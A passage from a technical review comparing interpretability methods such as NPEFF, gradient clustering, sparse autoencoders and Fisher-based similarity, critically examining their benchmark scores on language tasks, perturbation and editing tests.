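The prediction failed on the trained networks, where coactivation recovered the groups almost perfectly and Fisher cosine did no better than chance. Fisher cosine had already failed at the level of pairs, so the clustering algorithm did not cause the failure. Coactivation also did better in 99.6 per cent of the comparisons that used other numbers of groups.

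These networks suit coactivation very well, because each true group consists of the pieces, across layers, that serve the same input feature, and those pieces should be important on exactly the inputs where the feature is present. A language model may often need separate mechanisms on the same text, which would make coactivation less reliable.

The study tests a Fisher-based similarity between pieces of weights, not NPEFF. NPEFF starts from examples rather than a fixed list of pieces, and it allows several components to share an example. Its records also depend on both each layer's input and the effect of that layer's output, because the gradient for a weight matrix that multiplies an activation $a$ is $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. Fisher cosine uses only the effect on the output.

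K-FAC is closer to NPEFF in this respect, because it approximates a layer's Fisher matrix by combining statistics of $a$ and $\delta$. It separated pairs of pieces well, with a score of 0.94, so it captured most of the information needed to group them. But the clustering often failed to recover the correct groups, and its groups were much worse than coactivation's. Their ARI was 0.80 on the five VPD networks and averaged only about 0.06 on the 15 SPD networks.

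The 27 planted decompositions gave the opposite ranking. Fisher cosine partly recovered their known groups, with an ARI of 0.36, while coactivation scored about zero. But coactivation's pair score was only 0.47, below the threshold of 0.60 that Mayner had set for a working baseline, so Fisher cosine beat a measure that had no information about the groups. Mayner treats the result as a check on the instrument, not as evidence that Fisher cosine works whenever coactivation fails.

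In another constructed test, where Fisher cosine should fail, Mayner made mechanisms that respond to unrelated inputs but affect the output in the same way. Coactivation beat Fisher cosine by 0.48 in ARI. This limitation is serious for language models, where many different mechanisms could raise the probability of the same word.

Mayner also grouped the pieces of the 67-million-parameter language model. Its mechanisms aren't known, so Mayner tested how well the model could still predict text when it kept only some of the groups. The score was the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over a range of sizes, and lower is better. With 1,024 groups, K-FAC scored 0.0109 higher than coactivation, and Fisher cosine 0.0113 higher. These differences are large, since the average for the three main measures on the validation data was only 0.008. Even the control without directions did better than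 K-FAC and Fisher cosine, scoring 0.0070 higher than coactivation.

Two further tests covered closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. For example, the model should continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Removing the groups that coactivation had linked to this behaviour lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for K-FAC's groups. Running the model with only the groups selected by coactivation restored nearly all of the prediction, while using only those selected by K-FAC restored almost none.

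However, removing coactivation's groups also disrupted unrelated text more. These groups may contain more of what the model needs for any text, which would explain both the larger drop and the better recovery. The compression test is less open to this objection, because it compares the groupings at equal total rank. But it may also favour coactivation, because VPD trained the importance values to predict which pieces the model can do without, and the test consists of removing pieces.

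## Tests on labelled language tasks

Many datasets give a correct answer for every example, which researchers can compare with a method's components. Matena and Raffel used such datasets for what appears to be the only direct comparison of gradient clustering, SAEs and NPEFF on the same network. They ran SmolLM2-360M on SST2, Yahoo Answers Topics, CLINC150 and TriviaQA with *zero-shot* prompts, which contained no solved examples.

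### From mixed predictions to several factors

The comparison uses the same two scores as the early-stopping runs. A component is prediction-tuned if the network makes the same prediction on all 16 of its top examples. It is LnP-tuned ("label, not prediction") if those examples share a correct label but not a prediction. Only the prediction-tuned score applies to TriviaQA, because it has no fixed set of classes.

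Suppose a component's top examples on SST2 are 16 negative review fragments, and the network calls ten of them positive. The component is then LnP-tuned, which Matena and Raffel take as a sign that it represents one of several factors behind a polygenic prediction. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. NPEFF never sees the correct answers. If a component's top examples all share one, the component probably reflects processing that responds to evidence for that answer.
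2. The network's own answers to these examples differ, so this processing doesn't settle the answer by itself.
3. Some other processing must have decided the answer on at least some of the examples, so several factors were at work.
4. A method that returns more of these components is therefore better at separating factors that act together.

On this measure NPEFF did best. The table gives the share of LnP-tuned components on the two tasks with many classes, with approximate counts in brackets:

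| | CLINC150, 512 components | Yahoo, 2,048 components |
|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 20.5% (105) | 1.9% (39) |
| G-NPEFF | 1.8% (9) | 0.34% (7) |
| Gradient clustering | 0 | 0 |
| SAE | 6.3% (32) | 1.0% (20) |

Matena and Raffel repeated the SST2 and Yahoo tests on a larger SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters and on GPT-2 Medium, an older model from a different family. Each cell below gives the percentage of prediction-tuned components, then the percentage of LnP-tuned ones:

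| | SST2, SmolLM2-1.7B | SST2, GPT-2 Medium | Yahoo, SmolLM2-1.7B | Yahoo, GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 65.2 / 20.9 | 67.0 / 16.0 | 20.9 / 1.4 | 16.9 / 4.3 |
| G-NPEFF | 64.8 / 20.1 | 67.0 / 16.0 | 89.8 / 0.1 | 95.1 / 0.2 |
| Gradient clustering | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |
| SAE | 6.8 / 0.8 | 26.0 / 3.9 | 2.5 / 0.9 | 5.1 / 2.5 |

The ranking is the same on all three networks. NPEFF and G-NPEFF are nearly identical on SST2, as expected with only two possible answers, but far apart on Yahoo, where G-NPEFF's components mostly follow the predicted topic. Since the two methods differ only in the record they factorise, this is good evidence that the full Fisher matrix contains information that the gradient of the top answer lacks. Whether this information represents additional factors depends on the four steps of the argument.

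### Why clustering scores zero

A component can't be both prediction-tuned and LnP-tuned. If 99.7 per cent of clusters are prediction-tuned, at most 0.3 per cent can be LnP-tuned, so the zeros for LnP-tuned clusters add almost no information to the figures beside them.

One weakness of clustering is that it often groups examples with the same predicted token. In an earlier version of their paper, Matena and Raffel found that all 16 top examples had the same predicted token in 1,690 of 2,048 clusters on TriviaQA, compared with 384 of 2,048 NPEFF components. They conclude that having to choose one answer to compute the gradient biases the groups towards that answer.

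On SST2, however, G-NPEFF uses the same gradients as clustering and still gets 16 to 20 per cent. This may be because G-NPEFF allows several components per example, or because the matrix it builds from a gradient stays the same when the predicted answer changes and the gradient reverses direction. Running k-means on the gradients with their signs ignored could easily separate the two explanations. If the clusters then stopped following the predicted class, clustering's zeros on SST2 would have little to do with putting each example in one group.

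### What an LnP-tuned component shows

The first step of the argument is the strongest, because the components' top examples clearly have something in common that is related to the label. About 56 per cent of SST2's examples are positive, so 16 random ones would all share a label only about once in 11,000 draws. With 151 intents, chance agreement is practically impossible.

A component's top examples could share a label because they share wording. SST2 contains many overlapping fragments of the same review sentences, and fragments of one sentence usually have the same label. The top five examples of one NPEFF component include three fragments of a single sentence about "a fascinating glimpse of urban life" and two of another about "a lively and engaging examination". If 16 top examples came from only five sentences, and all fragments of each sentence had the same label, the chance of all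 16 sharing a label would rise from 1 in 11,000 to about 7 per cent. Keeping one fragment per sentence would remove this problem.

CLINC150 has a milder version of this problem, because people wrote about 150 requests for each intent and many are near copies. One component's top five requests are all variants of "can you put a stop on my bank account". A program that compared only the words of the requests would also group these together, and they would share a label. The network might still split its probability between "freeze account" and "account blocked", and the group would then be LnP-tuned even though the program used no information from inside the network.

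That hesitation also complicates the third step. Suppose a single factor responds to requests to stop an account and raises the logits of both intents by about the same amount. Small differences in wording then determine which intent is predicted, and the predictions are mixed even though one factor produced nearly all of the effect. We could call whatever determines the choice a second factor, but then almost every prediction would be polygenic and the score would not distinguish anything.

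The score also depends heavily on how often the network is wrong. If a component's top examples all share a correct label, and the network answers each one correctly with probability $a$ independently of the others, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is

$$1 - a^{16}.$$

This is 81 per cent for a network with 90 per cent accuracy and 15 per cent for one with 99 per cent. A network that made no mistakes would have no LnP-tuned components, however many factors contributed to each answer. So we can't tell which tasks or networks have more polygenic behaviour by comparing their scores. Comparisons between methods on the same task are less affected.

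The test will also miss some polygenic factors. If a factor favours "Negative" on 16 reviews but other factors outweigh it on all of them, the network answers "Positive" each time and the component counts as prediction-tuned. Matena and Raffel found many components on SST2 that were tuned to both one correct label and the opposite prediction. These seem at least as good a sign of competing factors as the LnP-tuned ones.

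### Why the share on Yahoo is so small

NPEFF's LnP share was 20.5 per cent on CLINC150 but 1.9 per cent on Yahoo. Yet ambiguous Yahoo questions, such as the one about the ballet school, suggest that the dataset should involve many competing factors.

The labels probably explain much of this. A forum category describes a question only roughly, and many questions fit two categories. If 90 per cent of the questions in a coherent group had the same label, 16 questions picked at random from the group would all have that label only 19 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent had the same label, this would happen 3 per cent of the time.

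Many components also don't correspond to a topic. Matena and Raffel print the top five questions for ten random Yahoo components, and only about four stay clearly within one topic, such as email or black holes. Others group questions by form. One contains very short, vague questions like "what's it?" and "what should I do?", and another contains questions about how to write letters, résumés and bibliographies. These may well be factors in how SmolLM2 processes a question, but they wouldn't count towards either score. On SmolLM2-1.7B and GPT-2 Medium, nearly four-fifths of NPEFF's Yahoo components were tuned in neither sense, so the test gives no information about most of the components.

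The same applies even more to SAEs, because very few of their latents follow labels or predictions. In the earlier version of the paper, Matena and Raffel trained SAEs on four layers of the BERT model for sentence pairs. In the second layer, 41 per cent of live latents were tuned to a particular group of tokens and under 1 per cent to a label or prediction. In the eleventh layer, the share for tokens was only 8 per cent, but the shares for labels and predictions were still below 5 per cent. Matena and Raffel describe the latents as fine-grained and complementary to NPEFF's components. That seems fairer than treating a low LnP share as a failure, since a latent tuned to one kind of phrase could still affect the model's answer.

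Among tuned components, a larger share of the SAEs' are LnP-tuned. For GPT-2 Medium on Yahoo, a third of the SAE's tuned latents were LnP-tuned, compared with a fifth of NPEFF's tuned components. NPEFF leads there because it has more components that follow the task's classes, not because a larger share of them capture outweighed factors.

### Percentages, counts and only 16 examples

The percentages also depend on how many components a researcher asks for. Matena and Raffel fitted NPEFF on about half of each dataset, kept the vectors fixed, and computed coefficients for the other half. The top examples below all come from the held-out half of CLINC150:

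| Components | Prediction-tuned | LnP-tuned | Number LnP-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.9% | 0% | 0 |
| 64 | 23.4% | 3.1% | 2 |
| 256 | 18.8% | 11.7% | 30 |
| 512 | 15.8% | 13.7% | 70 |
| 1,024 | 14.6% | 12.0% | 123 |
| 2,048 | 10.6% | 8.0% | 164 |

The share of components that are LnP-tuned peaks at 512 components, the number used in the main comparison, but Matena and Raffel point out that the count of LnP-tuned components keeps rising beyond that. This count doesn't measure the number of distinct factors. At 2,048 components, there are more LnP-tuned components than intents, so some must share an intent and may be fragments of one factor.

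The table shows that tuning is not just a result of overfitting, since it appears on requests that NPEFF never used to learn its vectors. An earlier test on SST2 with a smaller SmolLM2 gave a similar result. Of the components tuned to a prediction on the original examples, 86 per cent had the same tuning on held-out examples. For components tuned to a correct label, the figure was 82 per cent. None switched to a different class. However, SST2's fragments overlap, so parts of the same sentence could have been in both the original and held-out examples.

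The top 16 examples are a very small part of what some components cover. Matena and Raffel reran the method with more components and matched each new component to the most similar original one. Of the matches to a prediction-tuned component, 86 per cent kept its prediction on SST2, but only 47 per cent did on CLINC150. They suggest that many of the original components covered several predictions but favoured one, and that examples with that prediction filled the top 16.

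Quite different sets of components may also get nearly the same score. Matena and Raffel use the scores as a proxy for the quality of a decomposition when deciding how far to compress the records. On SST2, compressing each row to 128 numbers instead of 8,192 lowered the LnP share only from 15.2 to 13.7 per cent. In the earlier experiment on BERT, the components from runs with 128 and 8,192 numbers had an average best-match similarity of only about 0.4, compared with 0.82 for runs with 8,192 and 32,768. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two experiments used different tasks.

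### Rebuilding the effect of a better prompt

SmolLM2-360M does much better on SST2 if the prompt begins with solved examples, a technique called *in-context learning*. Its zero-shot accuracy is 63.8 per cent. Matena and Raffel drew 50 random sets of six examples, tried each set on 1,024 sentences, and kept the best. With that set in the prompt, accuracy over the whole dataset was 91.6 per cent.

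The network might learn something about sentiment from the six examples, or it might already have the relevant processing and only learn how to present its answer. To test the second possibility, Matena and Raffel built a classifier from the zero-shot components. They assigned a component to a label if at least 12 of its 16 top examples had that label as their correct answer. To classify a new sentence, they added up the coefficients of the components assigned to each label and chose the label with the larger total. The classifier uses only processing present without the examples, but combines it differently from the network.

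| | Accuracy | Agreement with zero-shot | Agreement with six-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 88.7% | 69.2% | 89.0% |
| G-NPEFF | 88.6% | 69.0% | 89.0% |
| Gradient clustering | 84.8% | 58.9% | 86.3% |
| SAE | 56–62% | 91.7% | 53.7% |
| SVD of gradients | 65.3% | 85.6% | 63.5% |
| SVD of activations | 44.2% | 8.7% | 46.9% |

The range for the SAE's accuracy follows from its two agreement figures. The SAE agrees with the zero-shot network on 91.7 per cent of sentences, so it can be at most 8.3 points less accurate. It disagrees with the six-shot network on 46.3 per cent of sentences, and the six-shot network is wrong on only 8.4 per cent, so the SAE must be wrong on at least 37.9 per cent.

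Matena and Raffel conclude that, at least on this task, much of the gain from in-context learning comes from adapting to how the task is presented. They attribute NPEFF's lead over clustering to its ability to represent several factors in one prediction.

The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. About 44 per cent of SST2's examples are negative, so the classifier built from the SVD of activations probably labelled every sentence negative. It agreed with the zero-shot network on only 8.7 per cent of sentences, so if so, the network labelled about 91 per cent of them positive. Given its accuracy, the network must have labelled nearly all of the positive examples and about four in five of the negative ones as positive.

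A network that favours one word this strongly may need only a different threshold. If it gives negative sentences a somewhat lower probability of "Positive" than positive ones, requiring a higher probability before accepting "Positive" could recover much of the gain by adjusting a single number. That would support Matena and Raffel's view that the network already distinguishes the two classes, but it would also mean that the experiment doesn't require a decomposition into factors. The SAE classifier behaved almost exactly like one that always answers "Positive", which would agree with the zero-shot network on 91.3 per cent of sentences and with the six-shot network on 53.1 per cent. This way of voting with the latents therefore failed, but the result is little evidence of what they contain.

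The network's preference for "Positive" also affects the tuning scores on SST2. Because 91 per cent of the network's answers are positive, 16 random sentences would all get the same prediction 23 per cent of the time, so NPEFF's 69 per cent of prediction-tuned components on this network is less impressive than it looks. A component for negative reviews will nearly always have mixed predictions, since the network calls most of these reviews positive, but not all. The "other factor" in an LnP-tuned component could then be a fixed preference for "Positive" that acts on every input.

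NPEFF's classifier also uses far more labels than the prompt. It uses the correct answers for up to 8,192 top examples, whereas the prompt contains six labels and was selected using another 1,024. A probe trained on SmolLM2's activations with the same labels as the classifier would show whether the components add anything to ordinary supervised learning.

The 89 per cent agreement with the six-shot network is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because two accurate classifiers must agree on most sentences. If their errors were independent, classifiers with accuracies of 88.7 and 91.6 per cent would agree on 82 per cent of sentences. The actual figure is 7 points higher, presumably because some sentences are hard for both. Agreement for gradient clustering is also 7 points higher than independent errors would produce, so the agreement figures give no reason to prefer NPEFF beyond its higher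 accuracy.

*When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) provides better evidence for the general idea that useful processing already exists in a model but is badly weighted. It takes attention heads and MLPs as the parts instead of learned components. Some of them classified well by themselves even when the whole model did poorly, and others always gave the same label. Across eight tasks on Llama-2-7B, rescaling the parts with 24 labelled examples beat putting 24 examples in the prompt by an average of 6 percentage points. This evidence is stronger because both methods had the same number of labels and the result held across several tasks.

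### Finding a known concept among the latents

Researchers usually test SAEs against labels by starting with a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, and looking for latents that identify it. In *sparse probing*, they pick a small number $k$ of latents and train a logistic regression on their values.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used SAE benchmark suite. On a public SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent had an average accuracy of 0.76 over 113 datasets, and five latents together had 0.80. These datasets come from a study of whether SAEs add anything to ordinary probes. The study added SAE probes to a collection of standard methods, chose the best method for each task on validation data, and checked whether test accuracy improved. SAEs at first looked promising in some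 settings, but better baselines produced the same results.

This is a hard test for SAEs, since a probe on the raw activations can use all the information in them and doesn't have to be interpretable. A tie would be a respectable result for an SAE whose latents people could understand. But the lack of an advantage removes one reason to think that SAEs find the network's own units, namely that their latents might have made concepts easier to learn from limited or noisy data.

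Chanin also checked whether the tests are reliable. A test's score should barely change when a researcher reruns it on the same SAE, should improve as the SAE trains, and should track the true quality of SAEs on synthetic data, where that quality is known. Two of the six tests, which remove latents associated with a concept and measure the effect on probes, failed badly. At some settings, their scores got worse during training.

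Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test. With $k = 1$, its score varied so little between reruns that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would be meaningful, whereas the older version with five datasets needed a difference of 0.035. It was still poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. For several of the 27 measures that were not reliable, each seed gave a different winner.

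The LnP score would benefit from the same audit. Running NPEFF on an untrained SmolLM2 with the same prompts would show how many tuned components come from repeated wording alone. A researcher could also use synthetic records with planted factors to check whether a higher LnP share goes with better recovery of the outweighed factors.

### Several latents for one concept

A concept may be spread over several latents, so looking for a single matching latent can underrate an SAE. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) allows a combination of up to three. Its tests use the image models CLIP and DINOv2 because some image collections have detailed human annotations. One collection contains photographs of birds labelled with features such as breast pattern, and another contains everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

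The procedure treats each latent as on or off and scores it by F1. Suppose a feature is present in images 1 to 4. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, so it has perfect precision but finds only half of the cases, and its F1 is 0.67. Latent B is active on images 3, 4 and 9, so its F1 is 0.57. The procedure picks A, removes images 1 and 2 from the target, and then picks B as the best match for images 3 and 4. At least one of the two latents is active on images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, which gives a combined F1 of 0.89.

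The LnP score has no equivalent of recall. A component's 16 top examples can all come from one intent even if the component is inactive on most other requests with that intent, or active on thousands of requests with other intents.

Combinations of latents matched the annotations better than single latents for every SAE design that Klotz and colleagues tried. But all the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so much of the annotated information was in the activations but not captured by a few latents. Some of this gap may come from the matching rule. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Their procedure counts the striped belly as present if either latent is active, when it should require both.

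Untrained SAEs also matched the annotations better as they grew, because having more latents makes a chance match more likely. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They then used an image generator to edit single features, for example by changing a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. Even a good corrected score did not always mean that the latents responded to the concept.

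For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Latents in the larger SAEs may have relied on something that usually accompanies the feature, such as the species or the background. Across all the SAEs, those that matched the annotations better also responded better to edits on the bird images. On the everyday scenes, match and response were almost unrelated for combinations of latents and negatively related for single latents.

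## Tests by intervention

Klotz and colleagues edited images and checked whether the latents changed. Researchers can also edit the network and check whether its output changes. If a component is a real factor, disturbing it should change the output on examples where the component is strong and have little effect on others. A latent that carries information the network never uses would fail this test.

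A failure is harder to interpret, because a real factor may also fail the test if the network's processing is redundant.

### Disturbing one component

Matena and Raffel test NPEFF by moving the network's parameters along a component's vector. To see why this should be selective, write the Fisher matrix of example $i$ as its norm $N_i$ times the sum of its components. A small parameter change $\delta$ then produces a KL divergence of about

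$$D_i \approx \tfrac12\,N_i\sum_k W_{ik}\,(h_k\cdot\delta)^2.$$

If $\delta$ is at right angles to every vector except $h_j$, only one term is left, and the effect on each example is proportional to $N_iW_{ij}$.

To get closer to this ideal, Matena and Raffel subtract from $h_j$ the part that overlaps with other components. Suppose two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.4. Moving along the first then has $0.4^2 = 0.16$ times as much effect on the second. Removing the overlap eliminates this side effect and keeps 0.84 of the effect on the first. If the cosine were 0.9, removing the overlap would keep only 0.19. Matena and Raffel found it best to remove overlap only with vectors whose cosine with $h_j$ is below a threshold, which was 0.5 in an earlier version. A perturbation therefore still disturbs close neighbours of its target, so the test can't show whether NPEFF has split one factor into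 several similar components.

Matena and Raffel do this with the projected vectors, then use compressed sensing to find a matching direction in the network's parameter space, and move the parameters a fixed distance along it. NPEFF doesn't determine which of the two opposite directions to use, because $h$ and $-h$ give the same matrix. The two directions have the same effect for very small changes but not for the larger ones used here, so they try both and keep the better result, which raises every score a little.

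The score is the average KL divergence on the component's top examples divided by the average on random examples. The table gives geometric means across components, which limit the influence of a few very large ratios:

| | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clusters | SVD of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, SST2 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.79 | 5.55 |
| SmolLM2-360M, TriviaQA | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 | 3.95 |
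| GPT-2 Medium, SST2 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 3.77 | 14.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Yahoo | 34.4 | 30.6 | 9.66 | 5.40 |

Some examples are more sensitive than others to any change in the parameters. If a component's top examples were all of this kind, its ratio would be high even if the perturbation had no specific connection to the component. Matena and Raffel therefore also compare the average norm of the Fisher matrices in the two groups. For NPEFF on SmolLM2, top examples had 0.82 times the norm of random ones on SST2 and 0.93 times on TriviaQA, so they were slightly less sensitive. The result was even clearer for the BERT model in the earlier version, where top examples had only 0.072 times the norm of random ones but the perturbations still affected them 18.6 times as much.

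A high ratio partly follows from the method, though, because NPEFF chooses vectors along which its top examples are sensitive, and the Fisher matrix predicts the effect of small changes along them. The test mainly checks where this prediction could fail, such as in recovering a direction for hundreds of millions of parameters from 16,192 numbers, or in making changes too large for the approximation. The recovery could easily have failed, so the result is good evidence that the vectors correspond to usable directions in the network. It is weaker evidence that NPEFF has divided the network's processing correctly.

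### Comparing the ratios

The ratio also depends on how common a component is. If a component is equally strong on a tenth of all examples and absent from the rest, even a perfect perturbation would have a ratio of only about 10, because a tenth of the random examples also contain the component. For a component found on one example in a hundred, the ratio could reach 100. Comparing ratios across tasks is therefore risky, and how common the components are may explain part of the difference in ratios between SST2, with 512 components, and TriviaQA, with 2,048. It probably also lowers the ratios for SVD, whose main directions are those along which the whole dataset's gradients are largest.

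Gradient clusters do badly on SST2 but come fairly close to NPEFF on TriviaQA. A cluster's centre is an average gradient, so it keeps anything its members share with the rest of the dataset. On SST2, this probably includes SmolLM2's general bias towards "Positive", and disturbing that bias would affect almost every sentence. NPEFF can give such a bias its own component. On TriviaQA, where the answer can be any token, a cluster built around one predicted token has less in common with other questions.

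On SmolLM2, G-NPEFF has the highest ratios, even though it finds far fewer LnP-tuned components than NPEFF on tasks with many answers. These results are compatible because the perturbation test probably favours dominant factors. Every perturbation has some effect on random examples. Disturbing the main factor behind a prediction can change the output far more than this background effect, but the change is much smaller for a factor that supports an answer with a probability of 5 per cent. G-NPEFF starts from the gradient of the top answer, so its components should mostly be dominant factors.

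But its lead may not be real. On SST2 the two methods factorise identical records, so the difference between 16.5 and 16.9 can only come from details of the runs. When Matena and Raffel repeated NPEFF from five random seeds, the ratio ranged from 13.2 to 16.5 on SST2 and from 9.4 to 21.6 on CLINC150. Both ranges are wider than the gap between the methods. They tested only 32 components on CLINC150, compared with 128 on SST2, which may explain the wider range there. In the remaining comparisons, G-NPEFF leads by 13 per cent on TriviaQA, and NPEFF leads by 12 per cent for GPT-2 Medium on Yahoo.

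The comparison leaves out SAEs, whose latents are directions in activations rather than in parameters. Someone could subtract a latent's contribution from the activation and compute the same ratio, but the comparison would be unfair. In a TopK SAE, a latent is exactly zero on most examples, so removing it has no effect on them. Its ratio could be very large even if removing it barely changed the output on its top examples. The table is therefore evidence only about methods that return directions in parameter space, not about whether NPEFF is better than an SAE.

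### Side effects of unlearning

In an earlier version of the paper, Matena and Raffel used NPEFF to predict the side effects of *unlearning*, which changes a network's output on chosen examples while trying to preserve it on others. They worked with SmolLM2-360M on TriviaQA, where one component's top examples were questions about the year various people died. Making the network forget when Mozart died shouldn't affect its answer about when Elvis died.

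For each of 64 components, they trained the network to forget the component's top example by increasing the KL divergence on it, while trying to keep the divergence small on a set of examples to retain. They split the component's next 24 examples into two groups of 12 and used one group to measure side effects. In the *mitigation* runs, they added the other group to the examples to retain, while in the control runs they added 12 random questions instead.

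| KL divergence (nats) | Example to forget | Component's other top examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 141.1 | 3.71 | 0.075 |
| Mitigation | 136.4 | 1.42 | 0.079 |

In the control runs, training the model to forget one of the component's top examples disturbed the others about 49 times as much as it disturbed random questions. The training never used the component's vector, so this test avoids the circularity of the perturbation test. The component's top examples correctly indicated which questions a different kind of change would affect.

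Similar wording might have predicted the same thing, since "In which year did Mozart die?" and "In which year did Elvis die?" differ by one word. A control with the 12 most similarly worded questions would show whether NPEFF adds anything to a text search.

Mitigation reduced the side effects by about 60 per cent for the 48 of 64 components covered by the table. In the other 16 mitigation runs, the divergence on the question to be forgotten stayed below 10 nats, so protecting the neighbouring questions had largely prevented the forgetting. If a question shares most of its processing with its neighbours, it may not be possible to remove it and keep them.

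### Repairing flawed heuristics

The 2023 version of NPEFF had the more ambitious aim of finding and correcting flawed heuristics. Matena and Raffel used the BERT model for sentence pairs. They kept the existing components fixed and fitted new ones only to examples the model got wrong, so that the new components might represent the processing behind its mistakes. Of 48 components, 4 raised accuracy by at least 0.5 per cent when perturbed individually.

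This success rate is low, but it isn't strong evidence against the components. Disrupting a bad heuristic helps only if the model's other factors favour the right answer. The heuristic may also give correct answers on many other examples, and the perturbation would then make those answers wrong. The four successes aren't strong evidence for the components either, because a search through 48 random directions might also find a few small gains.

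### Changing one fact about a city

The perturbation ratio counts any change in the output, whether or not it makes sense. In some stricter tests of SAEs, researchers know several properties that the network represents and specify how the answer should change. The editing scores given earlier come from one of these tests, RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024.

Suppose a researcher wants to change the country a model assigns to Paris from France to Japan. They run the model on one prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, and use an SAE to turn both activations into latents. They then copy selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and let the model continue. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. SAEBench's version of the test uses labelled examples to learn which latents to copy, so the test is supervised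 even though the SAE is trained without labels.

Vafaii and colleagues explain that the *cause* score measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, and the *isolation* score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score, *disentanglement*, is the mean of the two. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so its overall score is 0.5. Swapping the whole activation should give roughly the reverse, so its overall score should also be about 0.5. Scores are therefore best judged by how far they exceed 0.5.

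Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND has the highest recent scores. With about 524,000 latents, it scored 0.827 overall, with 0.800 for cause and 0.854 for isolation. A BatchTopK SAE trained on the same amount of text scored 0.748 overall, with 0.719 for cause and 0.776 for isolation. A public JumpReLU SAE of the same size, trained on 160 times as much text, scored 0.756 overall. BeFOND's overall score rose with dictionary size, from 0.786 with about 16,000 latents to 0.827 with about 524,000.

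Another baseline also refined its latents over several steps but trained its dictionary with an ordinary optimiser, and it scored only 0.685. So repeated inference doesn't explain BeFOND's lead by itself, although the two methods may differ in other ways that matter.

These gaps are much larger than the noise in the test. When Chanin ran it five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, the overall score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. By Chanin's calculation, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs would be meaningful. The cause score varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so a difference would have to be 0.075 to be meaningful. Since the overall score is the mean of cause and isolation, isolation must have fallen by almost as much as cause rose. The reruns probably selected somewhat broader or narrower sets of latents, which changed the balance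 between the two scores without improving the overall result. Cause scores alone are therefore a poor way to compare SAEs. They were also among the measures that gave a different winner for each of Chanin's training seeds.

It is less clear what one can conclude about the dictionary from a good overall score. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE did no better than the one whose decoder stayed near its random initial values. When labelled examples guide the choice among tens of thousands of latents, a useful combination may exist even if few latents match the network's own features. Chanin can't use planted features to check this, because RAVEL needs a real language model to edit.

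Supervised methods are a harder baseline to beat. In the original RAVEL paper, the best method learned directions for the attributes from labelled examples. Chanin also cites a comparison on the broader task of steering a model towards a concept. SAEs did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than *difference-in-means*, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. So when a concept is already known, there is usually a better way to control it than an SAE.

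A low isolation score may also result from how the network computes attributes. If Gemma derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language too, even with a perfect dictionary.

### Editing names in a sentence

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) address this problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They first show that separate edits are possible, and then test whether SAEs can make them. Their task is *indirect object identification*, in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They describe each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names first appear.

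The researchers use labels for these attributes to build a supervised dictionary. It approximates an activation as

$$a \approx \bar a + s_{\text{John}} + o_{\text{Mary}} + r_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average over all prompts. In the simplest version, $o_{\text{Mary}}$ is the average activation on prompts whose answer is Mary, minus $\bar a$, and the other vectors follow the same pattern. Replacing Mary with Anna then means subtracting $o_{\text{Mary}}$ and adding $o_{\text{Anna}}$. These edits controlled GPT-2 very well, so its activations do allow someone to change one attribute and leave the others alone.

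For an SAE, the equivalent edit removes a few latents and adds a few others to bring the activation close to that of a prompt containing the new name. The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task, but they gave less control than the supervised dictionary, whether they were trained on the task's own prompts or on web text. The supervised edits worked, so the way the network stores the attributes can't fully explain the shortfall.

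The researchers describe two problems that may contribute to it. In *feature occlusion*, an attribute that matters to the output is missing from the latents because another attribute has a slightly larger effect on the activation, as happened to B's feature in our invented example. In *over-splitting*, many latents share an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, so an edit limited to a few latents changes only part of that attribute.

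The supervised dictionary is better seen as an upper limit than as a competing method, since it starts with labels for the attributes being tested. The comparison also rests on the assumption that these three attributes are the right units. An SAE that divided the same information differently would score lower even if its division were closer to how GPT-2 works.

### Selective directions that are not factors

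A direction can have a very selective effect without being a single factor. Take the network with answers A, B and C again, where $u$ strengthens A's factor and $v$ strengthens B's. Suppose that out of 100 examples, two involve both factors, eight involve only A's, eight involve only B's, and the rest involve neither. Suppose also that in the examples with exactly one factor, that factor's answer has a probability of 0.5.

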